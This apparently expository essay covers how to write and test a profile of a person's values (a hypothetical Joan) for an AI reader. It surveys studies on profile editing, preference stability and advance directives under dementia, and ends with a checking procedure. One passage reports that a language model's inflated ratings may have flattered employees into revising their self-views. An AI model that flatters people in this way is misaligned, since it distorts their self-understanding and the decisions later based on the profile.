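A line-up shows only that the profile distinguishes Joan from other people. The sentence "She dislikes waste" might help her pick out her own profile, but it would still lead a doctor to refuse the ventilator. To catch that mistake, she has to see what a reader would decide based on the sentence. She first decides the case herself, then learns what the reader predicted and explains any difference. If she saw the prediction first, she might simply agree with it.

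### When the subject and the evidence disagree

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people disputed profiles of themselves. A language model read 90 days of meeting transcripts and chats from each of 20 employees of one organization. It then used a 92-item questionnaire to rate how each employee communicates, quoting examples as evidence. The employees rated themselves on the same items before they saw the model's ratings.

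In 411 reviews of single traits, people agreed with the model's rating 141 times, rejected it 142 times, and reached no clear decision 55 times. In the other 73 reviews, about 18%, they revised their view of themselves, adopting the model's rating in 31 and settling on something in between in 42. Some of these revisions look like genuine corrections. One employee saw examples of how much they talked in meetings and decided they had underestimated it.

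But flattery may explain some of the others. The model rated people 1.7 points higher on precision, which covers being structured, thoughtful and concise, than they rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. Several then concluded that they had been too hard on themselves. Another employee agreed that their messages were well structured but said this took effort and reflected how they wanted to come across at work. Both descriptions can be true. An assistant that drafts Joan's letters needs to know how she presents herself, while a hospital needs to know what she wants when she isn't trying to make an impression.

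When the model found no examples of a behaviour, such as snapping at colleagues, the system recorded a low rating, and people mostly agreed with it. That is a fair guess for anger at work, but it would be a bad one for Joan's medical wishes, because people rarely discuss ventilators in ordinary messages.

### Whether the reader follows an edit

Suppose Joan corrects a sentence. The correction is useful only if the reader's decisions change in the way she meant.

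The early evidence was encouraging, though no real users edited their profiles. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos and colleagues had a language model add a liking for one feature to the profiles of 200 people. The recommender then put more matching items in its top ten for every feature they tried. Dislikes were harder to add. Ratings in the training data averaged 4 out of 5, so few of the profiles used in training mentioned dislikes.

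In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt the same system and got a different result. They changed an invented profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery, and had the recommender score 330 films. Predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 stars, with about the same increase for romance, action and crime. Crime films' share of the top fifty rose from 28% to 30%.

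Their explanation is that the recommender had learned to predict star ratings for films that people had already chosen to watch. For that task, a profile helps mainly by showing how generously the person rates films, and the recommender used it that way. When Mamie and van den Bergh mixed one film that a person had liked with 99 others, the version with film descriptions ranked it no better than chance, while a plain list of popular films did much better. The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Ramos and colleagues averaged over 200 profiles and the crime edit involved only one, but the hidden-film test used 200 real people and its result is consistent with that of the crime edit.

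Asking for less of something in a profile can even have the opposite effect. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added sentences to profiles to request more or less of 94 kinds of content, from mysteries to films in which the dog dies. They measured how often a film with that content ranked above a film without it. With an embedding model, requests for less raised that rate by 4.7 percentage points, apparently because any mention of a subject makes the profile more similar to films about it. With a language model, the rate moved in the requested direction, but only by 4.8 points up and 2.7 points down.

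Most of that weakness came from missing information about the films. When Zhou and colleagues added a note to each film stating whether it had the relevant content, the drop for requests to see less of that content grew from 2.7 points to 16.8. An assistant might likewise correctly interpret Joan's insistence on living within an hour of her granddaughter and still suggest a care home that is too far away because it lacks the journey times.

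Real users have now edited profiles on a very large scale. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta shows people on Instagram and Facebook a list of interests it has inferred from their activity, and lets them add or remove entries. On average, 80% of the interests an Instagram user added were followed by a matching video the same day. In a randomized test, switching off everything that responds to edits lowered a slightly narrower version of this figure by 33.5 points, so nearly half of the added interests would probably have been matched anyway.

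### Accuracy or satisfaction

The 393 of these users who took part in a review rated 88.5% of their listed interests as accurate. Given Forer's findings, they might also have accepted some interests from a stranger's list, but Guo and colleagues report no such comparison. The rejections are more informative. In 41% of them, the person had watched the content without being interested in it, and in 29% the interest had been a passing one.

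People liked 11.6% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.9% of their other recommendations. Yet they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. These comparisons are between different videos, so other differences between the videos may be responsible. People may also declare interests they would like to have. For example, Joan might add classical music to her profile, press "like" on every concert and then watch videos of dogs. Whether the edit made her profile more accurate depends on whether the profile is supposed to predict what she presses "like" on or what she watches.

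*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had 19 users of the film site Letterboxd try recommendations with and without controls in ordinary language. Users rated their sense of control at 5.4 with the controls and 4.4 without, and the controls led to fewer recommendations of films they had already watched. But users liked 16% of the recommended films with the controls and 14% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

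None of these studies measured whether a person's own edits help a reader predict decisions that the person has already made but the reader hasn't seen. Shang and colleagues came close when they found that people preferred replies written from the model's profiles to replies written from their own self-ratings, but they tested the profiles before anyone had corrected them. Until someone measures the effect of edits, Joan's should be tested in the same way as the writer's first draft.

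### How fast values and preferences change

A correct profile can also go out of date, though broad values change slowly. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealand adults for three years and found that people's rankings relative to one another on Schwartz's values mostly stayed the same. But if everyone came to care more about security with age, the rankings would stay the same while every profile became less accurate. Bardi and colleagues (2009) found that when a person's values do change, conflicting values tend to move in opposite directions, and that people who had been through more upheaval changed more.

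Treatment preferences are less stable. In 2014 Auriemma and colleagues reviewed 59 studies that asked people about end-of-life care more than once. Only 24 gave usable figures on stability, and in 17 of those more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among healthier older people, and among people who had done some advance planning than among those who hadn't. Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. The studies differed too much in their methods and intervals to give a single rate of change. Those that tracked people's health found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences.

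Joan's acceptance of a ventilator is one of the less stable kinds of preference, because it is a request for treatment by someone who isn't yet ill. She may not notice if it changes. Sharman and colleagues found in 2008 that most older people whose treatment decisions changed over a year misremembered their old answer as the same as their new one. A plan that relies on Joan to report her changes of mind will therefore miss many of them.

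### Slips, new circumstances and changes of mind

If Joan gives a different answer next year, she may have changed her mind, or she may be no more consistent than she was last month. Asking the same question twice at different intervals helps to separate these. Suppose that $a$ is the share of yes-or-no answers that people repeat after two weeks, $b$ is the share they repeat after a year, and $c$ is the share of wishes that have really changed. If slips are equally likely in both directions,

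$$b=(1-c)\,a+c\,(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{a-b}{2a-1}.$$

If agreement is 90% after two weeks and 80% after a year, $c$ is 12.5%. Someone who looked only at the one-year figure would think 20% of wishes had changed.

A person's answers can also depend on when they are asked. In 2006 Ditto and colleagues reported that older people who had been in hospital wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after recovering than they had before, but that several months later their wishes were close to what they had been at the start. An interviewer who updated Joan's profile the week she came home might replace a lasting wish with a temporary one. It would be better to record the new answer with its date and ask again in three or four months.

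New circumstances can change a preference while the value behind it stays the same. In twenty years Joan's granddaughter will have grown up, and Joan may refuse the ventilator without caring any less about her. A reader can see the need to check Joan's answer if the profile includes her reason for it, but not if it records only "accepts ventilator."

### When to review

How often to ask again depends on how fast an entry goes out of date and how much harm an outdated one does. Let $c$ now be the yearly chance that the entry changes, $L$ the expected loss from a year with the wrong entry, and $K$ the cost of asking again. With a review every $T$ years, the entry is out of date for a fraction of the time equal to about $cT/2$, as long as $cT$ is small. The yearly cost is then

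$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{c\,L\,T}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{cL}}.$$

The figures below are invented, and assume that asking again costs $50 worth of time and trouble for each entry.

| Entry | Yearly chance of change | Loss from a year out of date | Review every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator after a severe stroke | 10% | $1,000 | 1 year |
| Lending money to her brother | 5% | $200 | 3 years |
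| How far she would drive to give away a chair | 2% | $30 | 13 years |

The $1,000 is a 2% chance that the decision arises in a given year, multiplied by a harm of $50,000 if it goes wrong. Nobody can estimate that harm with any confidence, but the square root reduces the effect of an error on the interval. If the true harm were four times as large, the right interval would be six months instead of a year.

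A diagnosis, a death in the family or a quarrel with her brother would each justify reviewing the entries it affects before the scheduled date.

### Which Joan the profile speaks for

If Joan changes her mind while she can still think the matter through, the new wish replaces the old one. A change that comes with dementia is harder to judge. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient, Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed thoroughly happy. She painted much the same picture again and again, and enjoyed a mystery novel although her place in it moved at random from day to day. Dworkin imagines that Margo, before she fell ill, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. The question is whether to follow that document if she now catches pneumonia.

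Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole a good one. People care about their critical interests even when pursuing them means less pleasure, and a life can go against those convictions after the person can no longer think about them. He also holds that we respect people's autonomy so that they can shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can no longer do that, so in his view the last decision she made while she was able to do so still has authority.

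Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes rather than following a plan for the whole of it. People who sign such documents may also know little about what dementia is like, and unlike other patients, they can't revise the decision once they find out. She also doubts that the earlier Margo has the right to bind someone who may share few of her memories and concerns. The present Margo enjoys her days, and Dresser thinks the law may protect her interest in staying alive.

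Agnieszka Jaworska, another philosopher, took a position between them in 1999. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, that is, think them worth caring about, long after they lose the ability to plan. If a patient can do this, her present values deserve weight as values, not only as sources of pleasure.

Dresser's point about ignorance seems the most important one for a profile, because a writer can do something about it. Joan could spend time with people who have dementia, including contented ones, before she decides. If she still wanted no treatment, Dworkin's case for following her wish would be much stronger. She could also state which self should prevail: "If I have dementia and seem to enjoy my days, treat my infections, whatever else I have written." This wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute, since the earlier Joan would still be deciding, but her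 sister wouldn't have to guess what the earlier Joan wanted.

### A checking procedure

These steps check a profile while Joan can still answer for herself.

1. Before anyone writes the profile, Joan makes forty decisions and gives a reason for each. Ten of them are rare and serious, such as the ventilator, a feeding tube, or selling her home to rescue her brother. The writer gets twenty decisions, four of them serious. The others stay hidden in two sets of ten, each with three serious ones.
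2. A reader predicts the first hidden set without the profile and then with it, and gives a probability each time.
3. Joan picks her profile out of four. She then marks any sentence that would fit the other women equally well, and the writer sharpens it or cuts it.
4. Joan looks at the predictions that were wrong and explains each one. The cause may be a gap in the profile, a sentence that the reader misunderstood, a slip in her own answer or a change of mind. Only the first two call for new wording.
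5. The writer revises the profile and keeps the new version only if the reader does at least as well with it on the first set and gets no more of the serious decisions wrong.
6. The reader predicts the second hidden set once, and that result is the profile's score.
7. Two weeks later, Joan answers a few of the hidden questions again, to show how consistent she is. The writer then gives every entry a date and a time for review.

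Software can do part of this. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model predicts answers a person has already given, rewrites the profile to correct its errors, and keeps the new version only if its score on those answers doesn't fall. The loop doesn't use the final test questions. Joan's second set serves the same purpose as those questions, because a writer who has seen the mistakes in the first set can fix those ten cases without improving the profile for any others.

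Ten decisions give only a rough score. If the reader gets eight right, the margin of error is about 25 points either way. The serious decisions can't support a percentage, since a reader who gets three out of three right could still be wrong more than half the time on others like them. They are included to expose particular mistakes. If the reader refuses the ventilator because Joan dislikes waste, that one case shows which sentence in the profile needs changing. When the reader gets a serious decision right, Joan should read its reasons as well, because reasoning from her age and sex won't work when she differs from other women of 68.
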